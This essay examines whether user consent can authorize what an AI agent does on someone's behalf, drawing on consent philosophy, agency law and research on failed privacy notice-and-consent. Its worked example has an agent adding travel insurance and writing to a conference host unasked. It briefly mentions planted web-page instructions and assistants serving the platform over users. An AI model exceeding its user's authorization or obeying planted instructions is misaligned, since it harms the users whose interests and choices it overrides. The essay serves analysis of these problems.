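# Can User Consent Authorize What an AI Agent Does on Someone's Behalf?

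## What must be true for consent to authorize an agent's action?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal for a user by choosing and taking actions, such as sending mail or buying things. The user is the person on whose behalf the agent acts, and the provider is the company that builds the agent or offers it to users. Delegation means giving the agent a task and some choice over how to do it. For example, a user who delegates a flight booking states an aim and leaves the agent to make the choices they would make themselves on an ordinary website, such as which flight to take and whether to read the conditions before buying. Some delegated choices involve money, private letters or contracts, and people usually justify the agent's authority to make them by saying that the user agreed.

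Whether that answer is good enough depends on what consent can authorize. Philosophers and lawyers have studied this question for decades, mostly in relation to surgery, medical research and sex, and their conclusions only partly apply to software.

Suppose a user gives an agent access to her mail, calendar and payment card and tells it to "book my trip to the Lisbon conference, up to 900 euros". The agent reads through her old mail for the dates and for hints about how she likes to travel. It picks a flight, accepts the airline's terms and adds travel insurance, keeping the total under 900 euros. It then writes to the conference host in her name with her arrival time. She learns of all this afterwards. How much of it did she authorize?

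### Three agreements behind one trip

When the user signed up for the service, she accepted the provider's terms, a contract that covers matters such as what the provider may do with her data and who pays when the agent makes a mistake. When she typed her instruction, she authorized the agent to do something for her. When the agent ticked the airline's box, it accepted the airline's terms for her, though she had never seen them.

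People tend to run these together under the heading of "the user agreed", and a sound agreement at one point can hide a gap at another. She may have read every word of the provider's terms without ever having asked for insurance. She may have wanted exactly this flight and have no idea what the provider does with her mail. The airline's terms depend on the instruction in a way that the provider's do not: if she never gave the agent the power to accept terms, it is hard to see in what sense *she* accepted them. (Agency law, the law on people who act for others, has its own rules for reading instructions, and they need not match the moral answer.)

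### What consent does, and what authorization adds

Consent is giving someone permission to do what would otherwise wrong you. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) compared it to magic because a person can change what others are allowed to do just by deciding to. She contrasted it with promising, which creates an obligation for the person who promises, whereas consent creates rights for somebody else.

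In an account of how consent works, Dempsey holds that acting on a person's valid consent no longer wrongs that person. Other people may still have complaints. If the mailbox contains a friend's confidences, the user's permission removes the wrong to the user but not any wrong to the friend.

To authorize someone is to give them the power to act for you, so that their act counts as yours. Consent alone does not do this. An owner who lets a friend stay in her flat has permitted the friend's presence, but if the friend orders a pizza, the owner has not ordered one. By contrast, in an example from *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig, 2017), when a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the corporation has filed for bankruptcy. Cases like this, in which what one party does counts as another party's having done something, are called proxy agency.

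Edlich and Vandieken (2022), in *Acting on Behalf of Another*, explain the mechanism as a transfer. A representative acts on someone else's claims, duties and powers, within some domain and with some discretion. That is why a lawyer can put a client under an obligation by signing a contract for him. On their analysis, a representative can act on a person's behalf even while acting badly, unkindly or against that person's interests. In their central cases, the client also loses the use of the powers he has handed over until he withdraws the authorization, though they allow that how much he loses varies. By contrast, the Lisbon user can still book for herself on the airline's site, so she and the agent might both buy a ticket.

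According to Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, to authorize something is to take responsibility for it and to transfer to another one's authority to carry it out. The person must understand that she is doing both, and intend to do so. Going along with something is not enough. A patient who merely submits to a doctor's order has not authorized the treatment, because he has not drawn on any authority of his own. Similarly, a user who presses "allow" just to get rid of a window may not have authorized the agent's action.

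A person can authorize someone else to use only the rights and powers she has herself. *Proxy Responsibility*, a paper on who answers for acts done through others, argues that a man who orders a killing has not killed "by proxy", since he could not authorize a crime in the first place.

One part of Faden and Beauchamp's account is hard to apply to software. They write that after an authorization, the two parties generally share responsibility for the consequences or the authorizer bears all of it, assuming that the other party acts responsibly and without negligence. That condition makes sense for a surgeon, who can answer for carelessness. If an AI agent cannot, then either the provider has to answer for it or the user bears more responsibility than Faden and Beauchamp had in mind.

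### The usual conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* uses the phrase "informed consent" as shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone with the capacity to decide. Medical and legal writers commonly break it into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. Two further conditions become prominent in delegation. The consent or authorization must have a definite scope, meaning the set of actions it covers, and the person who gave it must have the power to revoke it.

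Competence is the ability to perform a task, and Faden and Beauchamp insist that nobody can judge it without specifying the task. Some patients can understand a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated, dangerous one. Likewise, a user may be able to buy a plane ticket but unable to judge what it means to give software access to fifteen years of email.

Philosophers disagree more about how informed the person must be. A physician undergoing a procedure she knows well can give informed consent without being told anything, so disclosure is not essential. The harder case is someone who received a fair explanation and still did not understand. Faden and Beauchamp hold that she has not given an autonomous authorization. Other philosophers think her consent is valid because she had a proper opportunity to understand, and some hold that ignorance does not invalidate consent if she knows she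 is ignorant and takes that into account when choosing. This disagreement matters for AI agents because few users could say how an agent will choose between two flights, let alone what it will do when a booking page malfunctions. If authorization requires actual understanding, users can authorize rather little, whereas a clear page of explanation might be enough if they need only a fair chance to understand.

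The law has used three standards to decide which facts count for consent: what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would find pertinent, and what this particular person would find pertinent, given her own aims. For example, a reasonable traveller would want to know whether a fare is refundable, but a traveller whose mother is seriously ill might care about this more than almost anything else, because she may have to cancel.

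Consent must be freely given, which rules out coercion. Philosophers usually define coercion as threatening someone with a serious loss if she refuses, measured against what she has or ought to have. A person can lack good alternatives without being coerced. For example, a patient can consent to an unpleasant drug even if her only other option is death. One proposal is that poor options invalidate consent only when the offer itself has unfairly narrowed them. By that test, a provider's take-it-or-leave-it terms may well allow valid consent, but an employer's demand that staff run their mail through an agent or lose their jobs would not.

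Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent is not always ethically better. Part of their evidence comes from medicine. The 2004 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, a code for research on human beings, required researchers to inform subjects about aims, methods, funding, conflicts of interest, risks and more. Similar requirements spread to ordinary treatment, and consent forms grew longer and, at worst, incomprehensible.

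Delegation gives another reason not to require specific consent, because a user who had to spell out every act would have little need for an agent. The broadest form of consent is carte blanche, permission to do whatever the other party thinks appropriate. Bioethicists usually disapprove of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Faden and Beauchamp nonetheless accept that a patient could, in an uncommon case, autonomously authorize a doctor to make all treatment decisions. If they are right, breadth alone does not invalidate an authorization, and the question becomes whether the person understood how broad it was.

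The Declaration of Helsinki also gives research subjects the right to withdraw at any time without reprisal. If the Lisbon user withdraws her consent, that only affects what the agent has yet to do. She can stop it before it buys the ticket, but after that she can get only whatever refund the airline allows.

These conditions apply less strictly to some actions than to others. A nurse does not need to explain needles in detail before drawing blood. The case for strict consent requirements grows with the risk, the privacy of what is at stake and the conflicts of interest of the person asking. Checking a calendar for free days should therefore require less rigorous consent than charging a card.

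### Authorizing something and satisfying a rule

Someone can meet all the moral conditions for consent and still not give consent that a hospital or a court would accept. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, who is nineteen and wants to give a kidney to her injured twin. She is well informed, has thought about it for years and is under no pressure, but her state sets the age of consent to surgery at twenty-one. Carol has given informed consent in their first sense, an autonomous authorization, but not in their second, consent that is effective under an institution's rules.

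The reverse mismatch also occurs, and it matters more for software. Under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form was valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood it, even when the patient did not. A patient who had received no information could still count as having consented, as long as a reasonable person would have agreed if informed.

Faden and Beauchamp do not conclude that such rules are illegitimate, since institutions need something they can check and rules burden the people who must follow them. But they treat autonomous authorization as the benchmark for comparing rules. Other things being equal, one set of consent rules is better than another if it produces more real authorizations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer agreements that were never autonomous. They confine "informed consent" to medicine and research on historical grounds, but grant that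 the idea could be extended to withdrawing money or hiring an agent. The benchmark seems to apply there too. Clicking "I agree" may fully satisfy a provider's procedure, but whether the person has authorized anything is a separate question, which experience with personal data has made hard to ignore.

### How far a permission reaches

The Lisbon user gave one instruction and the agent took several steps, so much of the difficulty lies in the scope of the consent, meaning which actions it covers. Tom Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) examines rival accounts of what determines scope. According to the mental account, consent is a state of mind and covers what the person intends to permit. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) defends the underlying view that consent is an attitude and can exist without being communicated. The mental account is attractive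 because it gives people control over what they permit, since nobody else's misunderstanding can change it. The communication account also requires the other party to understand the intention correctly.

Dougherty rejects both, largely because of cases in which people are mistaken. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives an example. You lend a friend your summer house and say "please, bring your dog!", picturing a golden retriever, but the dog is a Labrador. Intuitively, you have permitted the Labrador, even if you privately wanted no Labradors in the house, because the public meaning of your words determines what you permitted.

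Dougherty proposes the Due Diligence Principle as a replacement. Under this principle, a person's consent covers an act if three conditions hold. First, she has given consent and not revoked it. Second, the available reliable evidence supports the interpretation that she intended her consent to cover the act. Third, any further evidence that the other party had a duty to gather supports the same interpretation. Conventions, past dealings and knowledge of the person all count as evidence. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes, and the other party can often get more by asking her.

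Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, thinks this merges two questions. Suppose you ask a homeowner if you can have friends over in his back yard. He nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words. On Dougherty's principle, your party falls outside his consent because your evidence is too thin. Ichikawa thinks the homeowner did consent and that you have a separate duty to check. If you ignore that duty, you are reckless about his rights but have not violated them. Dougherty's earlier paper, *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* (2018), defends a separate duty of this kind, to investigate whether a sexual partner is willing. People can accept that duty whatever they think consent consists in.

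The separation seems worth keeping for AI agents, because "you had no authority to do that" and "you should have asked me first" are different complaints. A user who would have been glad to have the insurance can make only the second. Woodard's more practical objection to the principle is that weighing conventions, history, personality and stakes is so demanding that the principle gives little guidance in a real dispute. An agent with full access to a mailbox could collect much of that evidence in seconds, but reading the mailbox is one of the acts in dispute.

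Dougherty and Ichikawa agree that a person can revoke consent without the other party noticing. On their view, if a user types "stop" and the agent keeps acting for the minute it takes to process the message, it acts without her consent during that minute.

In the Lisbon trip example, the user gave the agent access to her mail, which it needed to find the conference invitation. The accounts differ on whether her consent also covered ten-year-old letters that might reveal whether she likes a window seat. She probably had no intention about those letters either way, so under the mental account she gave no permission to read them. Under an evidential account, the answer depends on what people normally mean by connecting a mailbox.

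Her consent seems to cover accepting the airline's terms more easily, since anyone who asks for a flight must expect to accept some. It is less clear that she agreed to whatever terms the airline sets, including a nonrefundable fare.

Whether she consented to the insurance depends on how we read "up to 900 euros". It could be a limit on the price of getting to Lisbon, or a sum the agent may spend on the trip as it sees fit. Her old receipts might settle the question if they show that she always buys insurance or always declines it.

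The instruction didn't mention the host or anyone else. A good human assistant might well have sent the same note, and if the user authorized it, she is the one who wrote to the host. If the note also says she will be glad to join the speakers' dinner, has she accepted an invitation?

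## Why does notice-and-consent fail for personal data?

The Lisbon user accepted her provider's terms before the agent did anything, probably with one click. Under this practice, called notice-and-consent, a company publishes its terms and treats a click, or continued use of the service, as agreement. Companies have gathered personal data this way since the late 1990s, giving researchers more than two decades to observe how people respond. They have found that the practice rarely meets the usual conditions for consent, and that some of the reasons would be much harder to fix than others.

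### The American and European models

Under the American model, which lawyers call notice-and-choice, a company posts a privacy policy, and the law treats people as consenting if they keep using the service or don't use an available opt-out. In *Murky Consent* (2024), the law professor Daniel Solove traces the model to the late 1990s, when websites began posting privacy policies voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, endorsed the practice and took action against companies that broke their promises. Congress wrote the model into law for financial institutions in 1999, and about a dozen states had passed similar consumer privacy laws by 2023. Few people opt out. In one survey Solove cites, only 0.5% of banking customers had done so.

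The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, requires consent to be express. The person must do something, such as tick a box, and a box that the company ticked in advance does not count. Her consent must also be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and the person can withdraw it for the future. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing data. A shop can use a customer's address without her consent, for example, if it needs the address to deliver her parcel.

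Solove thinks the European model is far better than the American one because it at least requires some sign of agreement. But a click is little evidence of consent unless the person has some idea of what she is agreeing to.

### Hardly anyone reads the terms

Reading every policy would take more time than most people have. In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how much. They collected the policies of 75 popular websites, which had a median length of 2,514 words, and assumed a typical reading speed of 250 words a minute. From audience figures they estimated that an American internet user visited 59 different sites a month at work and 112 at home. Multiplying by twelve would count a favourite site twelve times, so they scaled the yearly totals down to 467 sites at work and 995 at home. If a person reads each site's policy once a year, the calculation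 is:

- 2,514 words ÷ 250 words a minute = about 10 minutes per policy
- 467 + 995 = 1,462 policies a year
- 1,462 × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year

That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when Americans spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. With shorter policies and fewer sites the total falls to 181 hours, and with longer policies and more sites it rises to 304. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, a number that Solove repeats, but it does not follow from the authors' own figures.)

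The least certain input is the number of sites, which McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate from weekly and monthly data, but policies have also grown since then. Solove cites a 2018 count in which the policies of the twenty most-used apps averaged 3,964 words, and at that length the same calculation gives about 386 hours. Obar (2024), in *Unpacking "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, found that reading a service's privacy policies and terms of service together took at least an hour for 57 of the 70 digital services he measured, and at least two hours for 34. The documents of TELUS, a Canadian telecommunications company, ran to 123,049 words, or 10.2 hours of reading.

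In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) studied how 543 undergraduates handled the privacy policy and terms of service when asked to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. 74% chose a "quick join" option that skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone had to go through the terms of service, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The researchers had planted two clauses in the terms, one about sharing data with the National Security Agency and employers, and another requiring users to hand over their first-born child as payment. 93% of participants agreed to the terms, and 98% missed the planted clauses.

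In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, this time with terms that required users to give up a kidney. 77.6% of participants skipped the privacy policy and 83.4% accepted the terms. When the researchers asked about any concerns, four participants mentioned the kidney. Since 83 people had rejected the terms, most of them may have been no better informed than those who accepted.

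The participants believed they were reviewing a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than someone opening a bank account. But people behave similarly with real products. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study in which Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked more than 48,000 users of software sellers' sites. Fewer than 0.2% opened the terms, and those who did spent around 30 seconds on them.

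Skipping the terms can be sensible, because reading them takes a lot of time and seldom changes anything. If consent requires only a fair opportunity to understand the terms, skipping them doesn't automatically invalidate it. But people hardly have a fair opportunity when reading the terms would take 244 hours a year.

### Short notices confuse people too

Smartphone permission lists are much shorter than privacy policies. Before installing an app in 2011, an Android user saw a list of what it would be able to do, such as read the calendar or send text messages, and could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 users online and watched another 25 install apps in a coffee shop. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Ten of the 24 people whose attention the researchers could assess in person did not know the list existed.

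The survey also asked each of 302 respondents three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and eight people (2.6%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. But some of the errors were serious. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of those who saw it thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card. Even the researchers wrote their question about the camera in the mistaken belief that apps needed permission to access a user's photo library. They later discovered that any app could view or edit it without asking.

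A fifth of the people Felt and colleagues interviewed could give details of a time when permissions had led them to cancel an installation, so the researchers did not conclude that the warnings were useless. Google has since changed Android to let users grant permissions individually, so these figures describe an older design. They are still useful because the warnings were only a few words long, so length cannot explain the confusion.

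Notice-and-consent fails partly because people have false beliefs about how much privacy policies protect them. In a 2014 Pew survey that Solove cites, 52% of respondents thought that a company with a privacy policy keeps all the information it collects confidential. In a study by Kirsten Martin, people who had read a privacy notice believed that it protected their data more than it did.

The GDPR already requires "clear and plain language", but simplifying privacy notices may not help. In a 2016 experiment, Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton gave people notices of varying simplicity. Solove reports that simplifying the notice had "essentially no effect" on people's comprehension, their willingness to disclose information or their expectations about their rights. McDonald, Cranor and two colleagues had earlier compared several formats, including a short standardized one, and found that people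 could not reliably understand a company's practices from any of them.

These experiments leave open whether any notice could work. In a study by Nathaniel Good and colleagues, people who learned what was in the terms they had accepted often regretted accepting them, so the information can matter to people. But a notice short enough to read has to leave most of it out. A few plain sentences can name the company, the type of data and the purpose, but they probably won't tell a person how likely the company is to leak or misuse her data, which she also needs to know when deciding whether to agree.

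### Companies design the choice

Even someone who understands what she is agreeing to has to make her choice on a screen that the company designed. Cookie banners, for example, are pop-ups that ask for permission to store small files that websites and advertisers can use to track a person's browsing. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, collected 680 consent pop-ups from the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom. They found that designs that steer people towards a choice, often called dark patterns, were widespread, and that only 11.8% of the pop-ups met minimal requirements based on European law.

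In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomized the design of cookie banners in a field experiment. Users accepted all cookies more than half of the time when the design was not manipulated, so manipulative design does not explain every acceptance. But when an option was placed behind extra clicks, users shifted strongly towards the options that were easier to reach. Many closed the banner without choosing. If an extra click can change someone's answer, the answer is weak evidence of what she wanted to permit.

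Other companies make people accept everything or go without the service, so they do not need to steer anyone. Solove argues that going without can mean unplugging from much of modern life. Accepting may also commit people to terms that do not exist yet. Thomas Haley examined the terms of 122 leading websites, and all of them let the company change the terms unilaterally.

The law partly restricts such offers. Under the GDPR, if a company makes a service conditional on consent to data processing that the service does not require, regulators presume that the consent was not freely given. California lets a business charge more to customers who refuse to share their data, as long as the difference is reasonably related to the data's value.

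It is harder to say whether an offer has itself unfairly narrowed a student's options when it comes from a social network that everyone at her school already uses. Staying off the network puts her at a real disadvantage, but that disadvantage comes from her classmates' choices rather than from the network's offer to her.

### Too many requests

If companies ask for consent more often and more explicitly so that people notice what they agree to, people may stop paying attention to the requests. Böhme and Köpsell tested this in *Trained to accept?*, an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Polite wording, and buttons that pointed to a voluntary decision, made people less likely to consent. The researchers' explanation is that people had become so used to accepting software licence agreements that the more a dialog looked like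 one, the more readily they accepted it without thinking.

Felt and colleagues saw signs of the same thing on Android, where about 90% of apps triggered a permission warning. Ten of their interviewees knew about the warnings but did not look at them during the study, and three of these volunteered that they used to look but had stopped. One woman had worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped worrying.

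The habit is hard to break by redesigning the request. Gerber, Stöver and colleagues tried colour highlighting, a social cue and a timer on notices about online tracking. They found no significant difference in which buttons people clicked, although with 167 participants they could easily have missed a modest effect. Changing the default setting did reduce acceptance.

Companies could instead ask for one broad consent, but people may then give less thought to what it covers. An American law used to require a video company to get a customer's consent each time it disclosed what she had watched. Netflix lobbied for a change, and Congress allowed a single consent to cover everything a person watches for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran objects that people asked about a particular video are more likely to consider whether they want others to know about it. Someone who signs a blanket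 consent may not think of the one film she would rather keep to herself. (Browser settings that send every website the same refusal also reduce the number of requests, but they mainly help people who want to refuse everything.)

### Harm that no single decision reveals

Even an attentive person considering one clear request might not be able to judge it. Solove gives the example of an online shop that offers a customer 10% off if she lets it track what she looks at. The discount is immediate, and she does not plan to look at anything embarrassing. But what the shop can learn about her depends on what she views later, what other data it combines with her browsing data, and what patterns its algorithms find among many other customers. It might predict things about her that she finds offensive, or reveal things she never chose to disclose.

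Solove supports this point mostly with argument and his own experience, not experiments. He has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell or let apps know his location. To assess one company properly, he would want to question its engineers, read its agreements with other firms and review its algorithms. Thousands of companies hold data about him. One expert's uncertainty is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If the harm comes from combining facts that a person gave to different companies in different years, she could not have seen that harm when she decided to share any one of them.

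A person who allows for her own ignorance may still be able to consent, so Solove's own decision about the doorbell could count as consent. People who believe that a privacy policy guarantees confidentiality cannot make that allowance, because they do not know that they lack information.

Even together, the repairs discussed so far would not solve this problem. Shorter policies, fairer banners and fewer requests could each improve individual decisions, but a person making any one of those decisions would still lack the information that matters.

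### Murky consent

Solove concludes that privacy consent is mostly a fiction and that lawmakers should stop trying to make it real. In his view, more explicit consent can make things worse. People click "accept" to get rid of a banner, and the company then has a documented consent that may embolden it to do more with their data, whereas a company that relies on people's failure to opt out has some reason to be cautious.

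He does not want to abolish consent either. Officials would then have to decide which uses of data to allow in countless situations, and some people do want to trade their data for discounts or free services.

His alternative is a category between consent and its absence, which he calls murky consent. It would give a company only a weak and restricted licence to use data. The person could revoke the licence, and a court or regulator could find it invalid. The company would also have four duties:

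- It must obtain consent appropriately, without trickery, and use stricter methods as the risk rises. An opt-out might do for low-risk uses, while riskier ones would need an opt-in, and the riskiest would need warnings or steps that slow people down.
- It must not thwart reasonable expectations. For example, if customers would not reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, the company could not get permission by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.
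- It must be loyal, which means putting people's interests before its own.
- It must not create unreasonable risks for the person or for society, given the benefits.

With these duties in place, it is unclear what consent adds. Clicking "agree" does not protect a company that breaches one of them, and a company that meets all four has already given people much of what they would want from consent. Solove answers that people should keep some room to choose, even if they choose badly. He compares this to medicine, where regulators keep unsafe and ineffective drugs off the market and patients choose among the rest. On this view, consent lets people pick among acceptable deals and leave them later, but it no longer makes an unacceptable deal acceptable, as the "moral magic" of consent was supposed to do.

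The proposal also depends heavily on enforcement, as Solove admits. He wants regulators to decide case by case what counts as reasonable, and he wants companies to feel uneasy in the meantime. That might lead a cautious company to collect less data, but a bolder one might assume the regulator is too busy to notice what it does.

### Could better procedures help?

In a published reply, Elvy (2024), in *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum*, accepts most of Solove's diagnosis but thinks that the law can make consent more meaningful. She draws on American courts that have started to examine online contracts from the customer's point of view. Her main example is *Berkson v. Gogo*, a 2015 case that turned partly on whether customers had agreed to terms that required them to take disputes to arbitration. The court asked four questions about such agreements:

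1. Is there significant evidence from the website that the customer knew she was binding herself to more than an offer of goods or services?
2. Did the website make the terms readily and obviously available?
3. Did the way she had to signal agreement, such as the button she clicked, obscure the importance of the terms?
4. Did the company draw her attention to terms that would change the rights she would reasonably expect to have?

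The court required the company to prove what the customer had agreed to. Elvy would ask similar questions about privacy policies, without treating them as contracts. A person could then have consented to only part of a policy. For instance, a customer might have agreed to let a shop keep her address but not to let it sell her purchase history.

Elvy also disagrees with Solove about low-risk uses of data. She finds it unclear where he would draw the line between low and high risk, and she argues that a company that relies on consent should obtain it validly at any level of risk. The principle is attractive, but it could mean more consent requests, and people already ignore most of them.

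The *Berkson* questions mainly address hidden terms and misleading design. They would not help with harms that nobody can foresee when the customer clicks. Many people may not read important terms even when they are highlighted, since Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that people almost always ignore software licences, however prominently companies display them.

But the test could protect people who never read the terms. A company that failed to highlight a surprising term could not claim that the customer had agreed to it, so the terms that bound her would be closer to what she expected. This would be progress by Faden and Beauchamp's benchmark for consent rules, because the law would accept fewer agreements that were not autonomous, even if it did not produce many more autonomous ones.

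Elvy and Solove agree that consent alone cannot protect people, and that the law should sometimes prevent companies from using it to justify harmful practices. They disagree about how much a better procedure can achieve, but the answer probably depends on the decision. A person can picture what happens if a map app sees her location while she looks for a restaurant, but she is much less likely to picture what a data broker could infer from five years of her movements. Solove limits his argument to personal data because he thinks consent differs substantially between contexts.

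## Do the same failures arise when people delegate to an AI agent?

In several respects, a person who delegates a task to an AI agent is better placed to consent than a person who clicks through a cookie banner. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the shortcomings of notice-and-consent as "even more acute" for AI agents, which can use and disclose many kinds of sensitive data over long periods without the user's awareness. That is a reasonable worry about data, but it does not settle whether users can authorize an agent's actions.

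The Lisbon user chose a task she wanted done, described it in her own words and set a price limit, whereas someone who accepts a privacy policy does none of this. She will also see much of the result. If the ticket is for the wrong day, she can complain, give clearer instructions next time or stop using the agent. People who give a company their data seldom find out how the company used it, so they can't learn from the experience in the same way. People also give assistants, accountants and travel agents a sentence or two of instruction every day, and it mostly works.

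### How the five failures change

People rarely read privacy policies, and terms still go unread when they delegate to an AI agent. A user knows what is in an instruction she has just typed, but not what is in the terms of the services the agent uses, and there may be more of these terms than if she had acted without an agent. According to *Anumati* (2026), an agent commits its user to the terms of each service it calls on, and may keep operating under old terms after a service has changed them.

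An agent could also help with this problem, since it can process a long policy in seconds. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes one that would make routine consent choices based on a profile of the user, pass unclear or risky ones to her, and let her review its reasoning. Freiberger acknowledges that fully automatic tools may invent facts or make decisions in ways that users cannot follow. Even a reliable tool would not make the user herself informed. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that consumer protection laws assume a human buyer receives and judges the disclosures.

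Users are more likely to misunderstand the agent than the task. Most people understand "book a flight" far better than they understood Android's permission list. But as the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents*, users know little about an agent's abilities before they try it. Even afterwards, they may struggle to tell whether it did the job well. A cheap ticket with a long layover looks fine to someone who doesn't know that a direct flight cost only ten euros more.

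A text box has no pre-ticked answers, so the provider has less opportunity to steer what the user asks for, but it has more opportunity to steer what she gets. Someone facing a manipulative cookie banner can at least look for the "reject" button, but the Lisbon user never sees the flights her agent passed over. The provider may have its own interest in which flight the agent chooses. An American bill, the AI AGENT Act, would prohibit large platforms from deploying assistants that work for the platform at the user's expense, which Tech Policy Press calls "double agents". Outsiders can also interfere by planting instructions in a web page that the agent processes.

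Delegating to an AI agent can reduce consent fatigue because one instruction can replace dozens of small decisions. But the agent then makes those decisions, and if it asked the user about each one, the fatigue would return. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 30 experts who met in Valencia in March 2026. The experts expect explicit consent for every decision to fail as cookie banners did.

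Delegating to an agent probably worsens the harms that no single decision reveals. An agent is more useful if it keeps information from earlier tasks, but that leaves more information to combine. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of an agent that schedules pet care, whose records could show when the house is empty. According to Inside Privacy, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned that agents with open-ended goals may unexpectedly find or infer sensitive data, which makes explicit consent difficult. Other harms are easier to notice when they come from delegation. A user will notice a ticket to the wrong city much sooner than a change in a data broker's estimate of her income.

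### Consenting to actions that do not exist yet

A shop already knows roughly what data it collects when it writes its privacy policy, but when the Lisbon user typed her instruction, nobody knew which sites the agent would visit, which flight it would pick or whether it would write to the host. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that agents can discover tools and other agents while running, and concludes that nobody can feasibly list every permitted operation in advance.

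Jenkins and colleagues show how this can go wrong even in a simple task. A user asks an agent to book a restaurant. The agent gives her address to one restaurant, fails to get a booking, and then books another that she might have preferred anyway. She has the reservation she asked for, but the first restaurant now has her address even though she will never eat there.

This suggests an argument against relying on consent at all. A person can consent only to what she can foresee, and a user cannot foresee what her agent will do, so she has not consented to it. Broader consent does not obviously help, because a purpose such as "assisting the user" rules out almost nothing. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office is concerned that organizations will define their purposes too broadly to make room for open-ended tasks.

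But the argument would also rule out hiring a lawyer. Someone who hires a lawyer to fight an eviction does not know which documents she will file or which precedents she will rely on, and may need her for that reason. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on economics and legal scholarship to explain why agreements between people nearly always have gaps. People cannot think of every situation, writing them all down costs too much, and sometimes it is better to leave a question open until they know more. So consent, whether to a human or to an AI agent, cannot require foreseeing every act.

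People can approve boundaries instead. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions already delegate by approving rules, not individual actions, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and outside it either refers the matter to someone else or does nothing. Since an agent often cannot be certain whether an action falls inside, the paper also gives a version based on probability. The agent may take an action *a* only if

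Pr(*a* meets all the conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*))

where R(*a*) measures how serious the action is, and the threshold α never falls as seriousness rises. Suppose the agent puts the probability at 90%. That might be enough to add a flight to the user's calendar but not to pay for it. The weakness is that the probability may come from the agent's own reading of what she meant, so an agent that misreads her confidently will not stop to ask.

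Medical research has a similar practice called broad consent, in which people agree to the use of their data or samples in classes of future studies. According to *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems*, broad consent is acceptable only if an ethics committee or another competent body approves every new study and participants can always withdraw. Even then, researchers disagree about whether it is informed. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* adds that such consent can last up to 30 years in Europe, and that the rules and values people relied on may change radically in that time.

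The comparison suggests that people can reasonably agree to acts they cannot foresee if someone else checks those acts as they arise. No committee could keep up with an agent that takes dozens of steps a minute. A second AI system might, but Kolt warns that AI monitors are subject to the same risks as the agents they watch.

### Why it is reasonable to trust a lawyer

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine hiring a worker to carry boxes across a room for a fixed sum per box. A vase then appears in her path. The contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore it. She knows that people would blame her for breaking it. She might have to pay for the damage, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel guilty. She can also recognize exceptions, such as when the boxes hold equipment that doctors urgently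 need and nobody cares about the vase.

AI agents come closest to having the shared norms, among the things that make this trust reasonable. The robot in the example had a narrow reward, but today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so an agent that uses one would probably avoid the vase. It is harder for an agent to know when a particular user would want to be consulted. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests this by giving a model an instruction and a proposed action and having it choose whether to act, ask for authorization, request missing information or refuse.

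Lawyers also have a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in the client's interest and not profit at the client's expense. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American agency law, to explain that the client does not have to list every prohibition, because the duty already forbids the lawyer to exploit gaps in the client's instructions. Under the Restatement, only people and organizations with legal capacity can be agents, so software does not owe this duty, and the law would have to place it on somebody else, such as the provider.

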